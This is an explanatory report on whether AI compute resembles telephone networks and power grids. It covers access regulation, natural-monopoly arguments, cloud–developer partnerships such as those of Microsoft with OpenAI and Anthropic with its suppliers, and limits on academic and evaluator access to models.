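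Competition on an old network can also affect whether a company builds a new one. An upgrade is worth less if competitors will take many of the customers. On the other hand, a company that already faces strong competition has less existing profit to lose. The theoretical model in Bourreau and colleagues shows that the result can depend on how much better the new network is, as in this invented example:

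| Profit of the company considering an upgrade | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Without an upgrade | 10 | 4 |
| With a modest upgrade | 16 | 8 |
| Gain from the modest upgrade | 6 | 4 |
| With a large upgrade | 24 | 20 |
| Gain from the large upgrade | 14 | 16 |

Extra rivals discourage a modest upgrade but encourage a large one, because the large one makes the company's service so much better that competitors on the old network take little of its profit.

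The same paper tested this idea with data from about 36,000 French municipalities. It estimated how the number of companies renting copper lines at the end of 2014 affected access to fast broadband, meaning at least 30 megabits per second (Mbps), in 2015. Each extra company made fast broadband less likely to be available in a municipality. Where some was available, each extra company reduced the share of households with access by about 5 percentage points. For connections of at least 100 Mbps, extra competitors made it more likely that some households had access but did not change the share that did. That fits the model, but Bourreau and colleagues urge caution because companies chose between the two kinds of upgrade at the same time, which could bias the estimate.

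The French study also found that each extra competitor reduced access to 8 Mbps connections by about 9 points, which raises a question about its main finding. An ordinary copper line can reach that speed without an upgrade if the customer lives close enough to the exchange. In Britain, among exchanges with similar numbers of lines, entrants were more common where homes were further from the exchange. If the same was true in France, longer lines could explain part of the apparent effect of competition. The study adjusts for population density and other local differences, but not for the length of each line.

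Other studies reviewed by Bourreau and colleagues found that sharing rules reduced investment. Minamihashi estimated that unbundling in Japan reduced the construction of new fibre networks by 24%. The reduction came from entrants, and the established company did not invest less. Fabritz and Falck found that BT built more fibre in British areas where Ofcom had relaxed wholesale rules. Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek found that stricter access rules reduced investment by established telephone companies across 27 European countries from 2004 to 2014.

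These studies make some loss of investment likely, although their findings differ on whether entrants or owners invest less. They don't show that a country must give up sharing to get fast networks. Europe had fallen behind the United States, South Korea and Japan in building them, but Japan also had unbundling rules. The British entrants' equipment was an investment too, and it would not have existed without access to BT's lines. None of these studies measured both the early gains in speed and choice and the later loss of new networks, so they don't establish whether the gains outweighed the loss.

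### Did opening the power lines reduce electricity prices?

After Otter Tail lost its case, American electricity companies still had no general duty to carry rivals' power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had replaced the Federal Power Commission, created one in April 1996 with Order 888. Companies that owned interstate transmission lines had to publish terms on which any wholesale buyer or seller could use the lines, and apply those terms to their own wholesale business. A companion order made them post the available capacity online and separate the employees who ran the lines from those who sold power.

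FERC let the companies keep their lines, but by 1999 it had concluded that owners could still favour their own power plants, and it encouraged them to transfer control of the lines to independent regional operators. Many states went further in the late 1990s. They stopped basing the price of generation on its cost, and many utilities sold their power plants.

These changes seem to have made plants more efficient. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) compared privately owned plants in states that restructured their markets with those in other states. For the same output, plants in the restructuring states cut labour and other non-fuel operating costs by roughly 3–5% relative to the others. Under the old rules, a utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to economise.

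But in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal (2021) found that prices rose in deregulated states relative to regulated ones, even though generation costs fell modestly. Sellers had raised their mark-ups, the difference between price and cost, by more than their costs fell. For example, if a plant spends $40 on fuel and $10 on everything else for each unit of electricity, a 5% saving on the non-fuel costs reduces its total cost by $0.50. If its owner also raises the mark-up by $1, customers pay $0.50 more.

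Open power lines let a buyer reach more sellers, but they don't ensure that enough sellers compete. On a hot afternoon when almost every plant is running, a company with several plants can push up the price by holding one back. Neither study isolates the effect of Order 888, because the order applied nationwide and both compared states that took different steps beyond it. The price increases are therefore stronger evidence against deregulating generation without enough competition than against sharing the lines.

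### What made sharing work?

Access obligations worked best when the owner could not use negotiations to delay a rival. MCI's year of talks with AT&T had produced no new connections. Under the 1996 Act, Verizon and AT&T also failed to agree on terms, but the law required arbitration of the remaining issues, and New York's regulator approved the agreement in 1997. The arbitrators had a rule for setting prices based on cost.

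Regulators also needed enough information to see when an owner was breaking the rules. In late 1999, Verizon's competitors complained that many of their orders in New York were going unfilled. They sent these orders through Verizon's computer system, so they could not serve new customers when it failed. The FCC and the state regulator investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and became liable for $10 million to its competitors. It also had to report its performance weekly to the FCC and daily to the state. By July 2000, both regulators had lifted the extra requirements.

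The risk of losing permission to sell long-distance service put much more pressure on Verizon than the money did. Under the 1996 Act, a local telephone company could sell long-distance service to its customers only if it met a 14-point checklist that included sharing its network, and the FCC could withdraw permission if the company stopped complying. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the quick response to the ordering failure as proof that regulation worked. But a group of states told the court that Verizon's competitors faced "death by a thousand cuts". The regulators dealt well with a failure that affected many orders at once, but small delays spread over thousands of orders would be harder to detect and prove.

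It is safer to limit the owner's ability to degrade a rival's service in the first place. BT kept control of British bitstream lines and was accused of deliberately slowing them, though the slower speeds could also have come from the difficulty of coordinating two companies on one line. Entrants ran unbundled lines through their own equipment, so BT could not slow those connections in the same way. But BT still maintained the copper and could delay repairs or installations.

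To address that problem, BT agreed with Ofcom in 2005 to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach, which had to serve BT's retail business and its competitors equally. BT still owned Openreach, so this was only a partial separation, like the one the FCC had imposed on AT&T in 1980. BT had faced several disputes over discrimination against entrants before 2005, but Nardotto and colleagues reported in 2014 that there had been no such claims since.

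That record turned out to be too favourable. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other telecoms companies for late installation of business lines in 2013 and 2014. The same year, BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company with its own board, but BT still owned it, and Ofcom continued to monitor how Openreach treated competitors.

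## Is training compute like a telephone network or a power grid?

Training compute needs enormous investment, as telephone networks and power grids do, but it lacks most of the features that made those networks monopolies. Several companies own large data centres, customers can use them remotely, and the chips inside go out of date within years. The comparison fits chip fabrication better, because one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

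### Six features compared

| | Local telephone network | Power lines | Data centres for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals duplicate it? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with enough money, chips and power |
| How long do the assets last? | Decades | Decades | Years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Does one user's use exclude another's? | Only when the network is congested | Only when a line is full | Yes |
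| Does its value depend on interconnection? | Heavily | Heavily | Little between data centres, heavily inside one |
| How fast does capacity grow? | Slowly | Slowly | It roughly tripled in 2025 |
| Can customers buy abroad? | No | Only across connected borders | Yes, unless a government forbids it |

Companies duplicate data centres despite the expense. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) quotes a description of building cloud infrastructure as "bigger than building a cellular network" and possible only for countries and major companies. Even so, the hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave have all built it. That makes data centres more like Bell's lines between cities than its local networks. The court in MCI's case did not count the lines between cities as an essential facility.

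A copper telephone line can stay in use for decades, but AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer therefore gets about 2.2 times (1.3³) as much computing per dollar as a company that bought its chips three years earlier. This should help newcomers, but in a shortage owners can still earn good money from old chips. Rental prices rose in early 2026, which suggests that ageing had not yet cost the owners much.

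Bell could connect MCI's customers without cutting off its own, but a cloud company that gives a rival 50,000 chips has 50,000 fewer for everyone else. A duty to share compute during a shortage therefore needs a rule for deciding who goes without.

Unlike a telephone, which is useless if it can't reach anyone, a model works just as well if its data centre isn't connected to any other company's. Narechania and Sitaraman see a weaker network effect in cloud computing. Developers learn one provider's tools and write software for it, which attracts more customers to that provider. Switching providers is then expensive, but a small cloud company's customers can still sell to everyone. Connections matter much more inside a data centre, because chips training the same model constantly exchange results.

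Computing capacity also grows far faster than older networks did. Epoch AI estimates that new AI capacity is doubling every nine months. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, expect American electricity generation to rise from 4,178 terawatt-hours in 2023 to about 4,500 in 2028, or less than 8% in five years. When the world's stock of compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the year-end stock is new, so a newcomer could in principle gain a large share quickly. But the hyperscalers bought most of the new capacity, and their share rose.

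A developer in Brazil can rent chips in Virginia, whereas a household cannot get its telephone line from another country. But this gives developers less choice than it seems to. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and the same American companies often own the chips in other countries.

### Is any part of the supply chain a natural monopoly?

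Almost every business with a fixed cost fits the literal definition of a natural monopoly, since two companies would pay that cost twice. Some economists add a second condition, that a newcomer could not enter profitably. McNish (2026) complains that theorists have turned natural monopoly into "a unicorn" that nobody finds. For policy, the more useful question is how much a second company would waste. In the earlier example of a town's water supply, a second company nearly doubled the total cost.

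*Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), by the legal scholar Tejas Narechania, makes the best-known argument for natural monopoly in AI. Training a model costs a lot, but answering one more query costs little. The average cost of a query therefore falls as the number of queries rises, and one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two. The paper adds that the first company on the market collects user data before any competitor can, and can use it to improve its product, which attracts more users.

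Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They use round figures of $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. If two companies each trained one and split the customers, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. They also doubt that user data matters as much as it did, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

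The 17% is probably too low, because final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If the same ratio applied here, the fixed cost would be about $10 billion. One company would then spend $15 billion and two would spend $25 billion, or 67% more. Not all of the extra spending would be waste, since two laboratories may discover different things, and a follower can copy much of what the leader has learned. The evidence fits a market with room for a few leading developers better than one with room for only one. In an interview summarised in *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania also allows for a "natural oligopoly".

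**Data centres.** The high cost of training a model does not make data centres a natural monopoly, because it is a fixed cost of the model and not of the building. For a data-centre owner, a training run is a sale. When the building is full, the owner needs another one, and a competitor can often build it for about the same price. Suppose that every cloud company spends $2 billion on software and staff, each data centre costs $30 billion, and the world needs ten of them:

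one company: 2 + 10 × 30 = $302 billion

five companies: 5 × 2 + 10 × 30 = $310 billion

Competition among five companies adds less than 3% to the cost. Real cloud companies have other advantages of scale, such as discounts on chips, but these would have to be very large to make the market resemble the water supply.

Data centres are also easier to repurpose than water mains. As Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains, fixed costs keep competitors out mainly when a company can't recover them by putting the asset to another use. Nobody can dig up a telephone line and use it profitably in another town. The AI company xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, but its new owner, SpaceX, later rented the whole data centre to Anthropic.

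Chip design has economies of scale because a finished design costs nothing to reuse. Yet Google and Amazon have developed chips that supply a substantial share of the world's AI compute, which suggests that the market is large enough to support several designs. Nvidia's dominance is therefore better evidence of a strong product and a head start than of a natural monopoly.

**Chip fabrication** is the layer that comes closest to passing the test. According to Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, which uses figures from 2023, a new factory takes several years and around $10 billion to build. Narechania and Sitaraman report that only Samsung makes chips with features as small as TSMC's, and that fewer companies have been able to keep up as chips have become more sophisticated. The larger barrier is probably the cost of learning to make each new generation of chips, which a second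 manufacturer would have to pay again. The cost of one factory doesn't explain TSMC's position, because TSMC runs many. ASML's monopoly in the most advanced lithography machines, which sell for up to $200 million each, has a similar basis in the cost of learning.

### How long does an advantage in compute last?

A railway that had laid the only track through a valley could expect to profit from it for decades. Goldstein and Salib argue that railways would have been much less of a problem if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, the rate they cite for training a model of a given quality. At that rate, matching a model two years later costs an eighth as much. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes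 the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib answer that other companies can now use the published results without repeating that research.

Running models has become cheaper too. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of performance fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2021 and late 2024.

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on how quickly followers catch up. On 3 December 2026 the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the first day a public closed model matched the open model's score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi scored 337, and the first closed model to match that was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose successor led with 368 by December. The best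 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, so the lag at release shows no obvious trend.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026, up from an earlier estimate of three. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would inflate their scores. All these comparisons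 exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

By any of these measures, a leader cannot keep a capability to itself for long. But a few months' lead can still be very profitable if customers want the best model. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

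### Why the owners may still have power

AI still depends on the owners of compute, even as open-weight models spread. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory would take 38 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone can download the model for free, but most people would have to rent the chips to run it. Training such a model takes a much larger cluster. Amazon, itself a hyperscaler, makes Ergo, the best American alternative to the closed models.

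Narechania and Sitaraman made this argument before either model existed. They warned that cloud owners could favour their own models over open ones, or profit from other people's open work. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a cloud database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. A company may also release software for free to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android.

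Frontier-scale clusters are also much scarcer than compute in general. About 16 million H100-equivalents may have been running at the end of 2025, but a developer that needed 200,000 in one place had few sellers to choose from. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025 and may have included a large premium. The deal shows that a competitor will sell capacity at a high enough price, but a smaller developer could not have afforded that price.

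New data centres could relieve this scarcity, but their builders need chips and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. Electricity may be less of a limit nationally than locally. Litowitz and colleagues calculate that AI used only 1.6% of American electricity in 2024, and conclude that hardware deployment was the tighter constraint that year, but a company can still be delayed by the wait for a grid connection at a particular site. Neither limit makes data centres a natural monopoly, and new chip factories and power plants could ease both. While the shortages last, though, the owners of existing data centres can choose whom to serve.

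### Which remedies carry over?

Narechania and Sitaraman want regulators to set rules in advance, because antitrust cases take years and usually deal with one company at a time. They propose different tools for different layers, including structural separation, equal access and public compute.

Structural separation would work best between data centres and models. Renting out computing capacity is a distinct business, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already compete with the data centre owners' own models. The break-up of AT&T worked under similar conditions. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the ban on railways carrying their own goods as a rule that is easy to enforce, but the coal railways evaded it for years by selling their coal before shipping it. A cloud company might similarly evade a separation rule through an exclusive contract with a developer it doesn't own.

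Separating chip design from data centres would be riskier. Google became Nvidia's largest rival by designing chips for its own data centres, so a ban on combining the two businesses might have protected Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators may want to leave these two layers together and separate both from the layers above.

Equal access is harder to require for compute than for telephone lines because chips are in short supply. Slawson imagines Microsoft dominating cloud computing and then cutting off every AI company except OpenAI. If Microsoft had idle chips it could have sold at a profit, a court could easily find the refusal unlawful. If it used the chips to make its own model much better, the refusal would probably be lawful. If the chips improved its model only slightly, a court would have to guess Microsoft's motive. Under one strict American test, the owner wins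 if it has any conceivable purpose other than excluding a rival. Slawson therefore proposes "compute neutrality" laws, which would make suppliers allocate chips as if their only business were selling compute.

Publishing prices and charging everyone the same would be simpler, but the prices would be hard to set. The American telephone regulator based its access prices on the cost of a modern network. If AI chips become 30% more cost-effective a year, that method would cut the rent on a chip by about 23% a year, and by more than half after three years. Owners would stop building unless they could earn back most of their money early, so a price cap set too low would prolong the shortage.

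For chip fabrication, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest requiring manufacturers to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. This resembles the order that opened the St Louis railway bridges to outsiders. A break-up would help less, because each new company would have to pay for the research whose cost already keeps rivals out. Governments can instead subsidise a second supplier, though Narechania and Sitaraman warn that subsidies can also strengthen the companies already in the lead. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors. The programme aimed for at least two large manufacturing clusters in the United States but did not require different companies to run them.

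The sharpest disagreement is over models. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider making developers offer their models to all customers on equal terms. They argue that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. Goldstein and Salib think regulating model developers like a utility "would be a disaster for AI", because nobody can predict which research will succeed and many companies need to try different approaches. They also think temporary profits encourage invention, and recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) similarly argues that acting before any harm occurs could reduce competition in generative AI.

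Open-weight models lag only briefly behind the leading ones, which supports the critics on this point, since a regulator would probably take longer to set a price for a model than competitors would take to match it. But Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and say they are agnostic about whether the leading companies in those markets will stay ahead.

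## Do compute suppliers control the developers and researchers who depend on them?

Compute suppliers have restricted where OpenAI could train and sell its models, and they have learned a lot about the finances and technology of developers that compete with them. There is little public evidence that suppliers have decided what OpenAI or Anthropic builds. By 2026 OpenAI had negotiated an end to most of Microsoft's exclusive rights. Anthropic had spread its purchases over several suppliers, but it had to promise to pay them hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not it used the capacity. University researchers have much less bargaining power. They have become rarer in research on the largest models, though it is hard to show that suppliers steered them away from it.

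### What the cloud companies got for their money

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They blacked out confidential details and attributed many findings only to "at least one" partnership, so readers often cannot tell which companies did what. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

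Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by then, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The investors received shares or rights to profits, and in some cases part of the developer's revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares had no voting rights, but the deals offered other kinds of influence. At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. The published findings include no case of a supplier overruling a developer.

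Exclusivity terms had a more direct effect. One cloud company sought "parity", meaning its partner's models would be available on its cloud at the same time, with the same features and at the same price as anywhere else. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a model through its own service first or keep a better version for its own customers. Several deals also limited what developers could offer other cloud companies.

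The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. In September 2023 Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, which matched Amazon's first investment. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, gets it all back in fees, and spends $2.4 billion on providing the service:

net cost of the shares = 4 − 4 + 2.4 = $2.4 billion

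It has paid $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. The risk is also limited because the chips have other uses. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could use the capacity itself or resell it if its partner ran out of money.

All three cloud companies develop their own models, so the information they get from their partners is sensitive. One received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. A supplier could use this information to build a rival product or decide which markets to enter. FTC staff thought the size of the advantage needed further study.

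The developers also gained from these deals. They got larger discounts than some the cloud companies advertised, a say in the design of new chips, and access to the clouds' business customers. But leaving became harder the longer they stayed. Software written for Nvidia's chips has to be changed to run on Amazon's, and OpenAI appears to have still been moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so.

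### How Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI eroded

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in July 2019 and later built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone. In January 2023 they renewed the exclusive arrangement for all of OpenAI's research, products and services. Microsoft also had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, and in November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could continue the work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. This put Microsoft in a strong position, because it could threaten to continue without OpenAI, which could not easily replace Microsoft as its supplier.

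But Microsoft couldn't build data centres as fast as OpenAI wanted. It told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and in October the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders were complaining about slow server deliveries. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software, so OpenAI could train its models on almost any supplier's chips before it could sell them through most other clouds.

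OpenAI then made a deal that strained Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. In February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, and made Amazon the only outside distributor of its business platform, Frontier. According to index.vn, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership was limiting the company's reach among business customers.

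Later that month, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could serve customers on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. But OpenAI's products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder and will collect a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

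For several years, Microsoft's terms limited where OpenAI could buy computing capacity and where businesses could buy OpenAI's models. There is no comparable public evidence that Microsoft chose OpenAI's research projects.

Microsoft's reasons for giving way are less clear. As a shareholder, it would lose money if a lack of chips or customers held OpenAI back, so looser terms may have suited it. This resembles the Chicago School's argument that a monopolist benefits from efficient customers. Competition between suppliers must also have helped. OpenAI could turn to Amazon, Oracle and others with data centres and money, while MCI could reach its customers only through AT&T.

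### Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals

Anthropic buys compute from three hyperscalers and from SpaceX, all of which develop competing models. It had to describe these contracts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts for the three hyperscalers from an amended filing in November.

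| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or in part if Microsoft never delivers the capacity |
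| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January or March 2027 |

The hyperscalers' figures are minimums. If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon, it would still owe the other $30 billion, subject to some exceptions. The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or about six years of Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter 2026 pace.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the lower end at $542 billion, while the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates roughly $800 billion. Zinner warns against treating any of these totals as a fixed debt, because Anthropic can cancel some contracts and others depend on what suppliers deliver.

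Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. FTC staff had raised the same concerns. But companies list many possible risks in their warnings to investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that a supplier had done either.

The SpaceX contract carries the most immediate risk. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, and SpaceX can give notice as easily as Anthropic can. Elon Musk wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose part of the capacity in early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May.

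Replacements might not be ready by then. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) points to $213.8 billion of commitments that include a right to cancel or depend on another company's financing, facilities or approval. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. When the SpaceX contract was worth only $1.25 billion a month, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

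Cutting Anthropic off would also be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic is reportedly its largest customer, and at full delivery SpaceX would lose about $37 billion a year unless it rented the chips to someone else, which it probably could during a shortage. SpaceX's power over Anthropic therefore depends heavily on how scarce chips are when the notice periods begin.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on its competitors. It has spent years on software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes switching between them technically easier. It has also begun to lease data centres through its Anthropic Direct programme, in which partners provide the sites and power. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. The chip company Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's equipment rent at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show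 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Leasing data centres makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies, but it will still need chips, and chip design is more concentrated than cloud computing.

### Who has the stronger hand?

The suppliers cannot outvote Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Its founders will jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. The investment agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own limit.

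Future funding also gives the suppliers influence. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, some of which it can postpone if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in instalments that become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for using computing capacity under its Amazon contracts. This is the circular spending of 2023 on a larger scale, but Amazon would now fund a smaller share of it. Amazon's first $4 billion matched Anthropic's spending commitment. Its latest $5 billion investment and the further $15 billion would cover only 18% of the $110 billion minimum, so Anthropic's customers and other investors will have to pay for most of it. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, which makes the threat of delayed funding less serious.

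All this looks more like mutual dependence than control. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own part of Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and use its models, so they would hurt themselves by withholding chips from it. If Anthropic failed, they would also struggle to collect the minimum payments.

Suppliers and developers do not share the risks equally, though. A supplier can rent its chips to someone else when they are scarce, and the minimum payments protect it when they are plentiful. Anthropic has to pay in both cases, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Zinner reports that Anthropic's computing costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025. Fast growth had cut that ratio to 55% a year later, but a slump in sales would raise it again.

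Large developers also have power as buyers, and smaller ones may suffer for it. One cloud company complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts. FTC staff did not know whether the situation had improved since. The exclusion may have been unintended, since suppliers have good commercial reasons to prefer big customers with long contracts. But the evidence suggests that the partnerships may have harmed developers outside them more than those inside.

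Outsiders still see only part of these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and counted eighteen business ties. The two companies named each other in only four of them. For example, the prospectus did not name Akamai, although Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it.

### What can universities still study?

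University laboratories cannot offer suppliers ten-year contracts, and companies have largely taken over training large models. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which used a broader list of notable models, attributed nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Universities remained the leading source of highly cited research, even though they trained few of the largest models.

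*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that teams made up only of academics had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics increasingly worked with models that companies had trained and released. The paper says this change coincided with the growing gap in compute. But companies were also hiring many of the field's researchers at the time, and that alone would have moved research on large models out of universities.

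For the very largest models, though, the gap is so wide that the cause is hardly in doubt. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their equipment in 2024 and measured what it could train. Their results were more encouraging than many had assumed. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, had used 64 chips for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that an academic group could train the same model with 4 chips in 18 days:

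64 × 3 = 192 chip-days, against 4 × 18 = 72 chip-days

More efficient settings thus saved more than 60% of the computing time. But no improvement in settings will close the gap with a run of Grok 4's size, which would take nearly 20 million chip-days on H100s, about 270,000 times as many.

It is harder to show that suppliers influence which questions academics ask. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined faculty funding at four leading North American universities. More than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that financial ties were common, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may choose to fund people who already work on topics they like.

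*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that free cloud credits may also steer academics towards topics that suit the supplier's platform and make results harder to reproduce, but it doesn't measure either effect. A stronger test would check whether researchers who won credits later chose different topics from applicants who narrowly missed out. An email from a supplier asking a laboratory to drop a project would be more direct evidence of control.

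One clear way companies influence academic research is through the models they release. Academics who can't afford to train a large model can examine the inner workings only of models whose parameters a developer has published, so the developer affects what they can study even without contacting them.

### Evaluators need permission more than chips

More compute would not solve every problem that outside researchers face, because some of them need access to models that companies keep private.

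| Research task | Compute needed | Developer's permission needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a frontier training run | Enormous | No, but the developer may keep the method secret |
| Examine the inner workings of an open-weight model | Moderate to large | No |
| Test a closed model already on sale | Little, since the developer runs the model | Yes, through its terms of use |
| Test a closed model before its release | Little, since the developer runs the model | Yes |
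| Examine the inner workings of a closed model | Moderate to large | Yes |

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could become dangerous, mostly works with closed models. It wants to examine them before release, and it often needs information that ordinary customers don't get, such as a record of the model's reasoning. Even if METR owned a large data centre, it couldn't test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement.

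A developer can attach conditions when it agrees to an outside evaluation. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it unusually sensitive information under a confidentiality agreement. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public account of the work. METR disclosed this arrangement, and there is no evidence that OpenAI used it to change a conclusion. Still, needing a company's approval to publish an evaluation of its model is a more specific form of dependence than any that the studies of university funding found.

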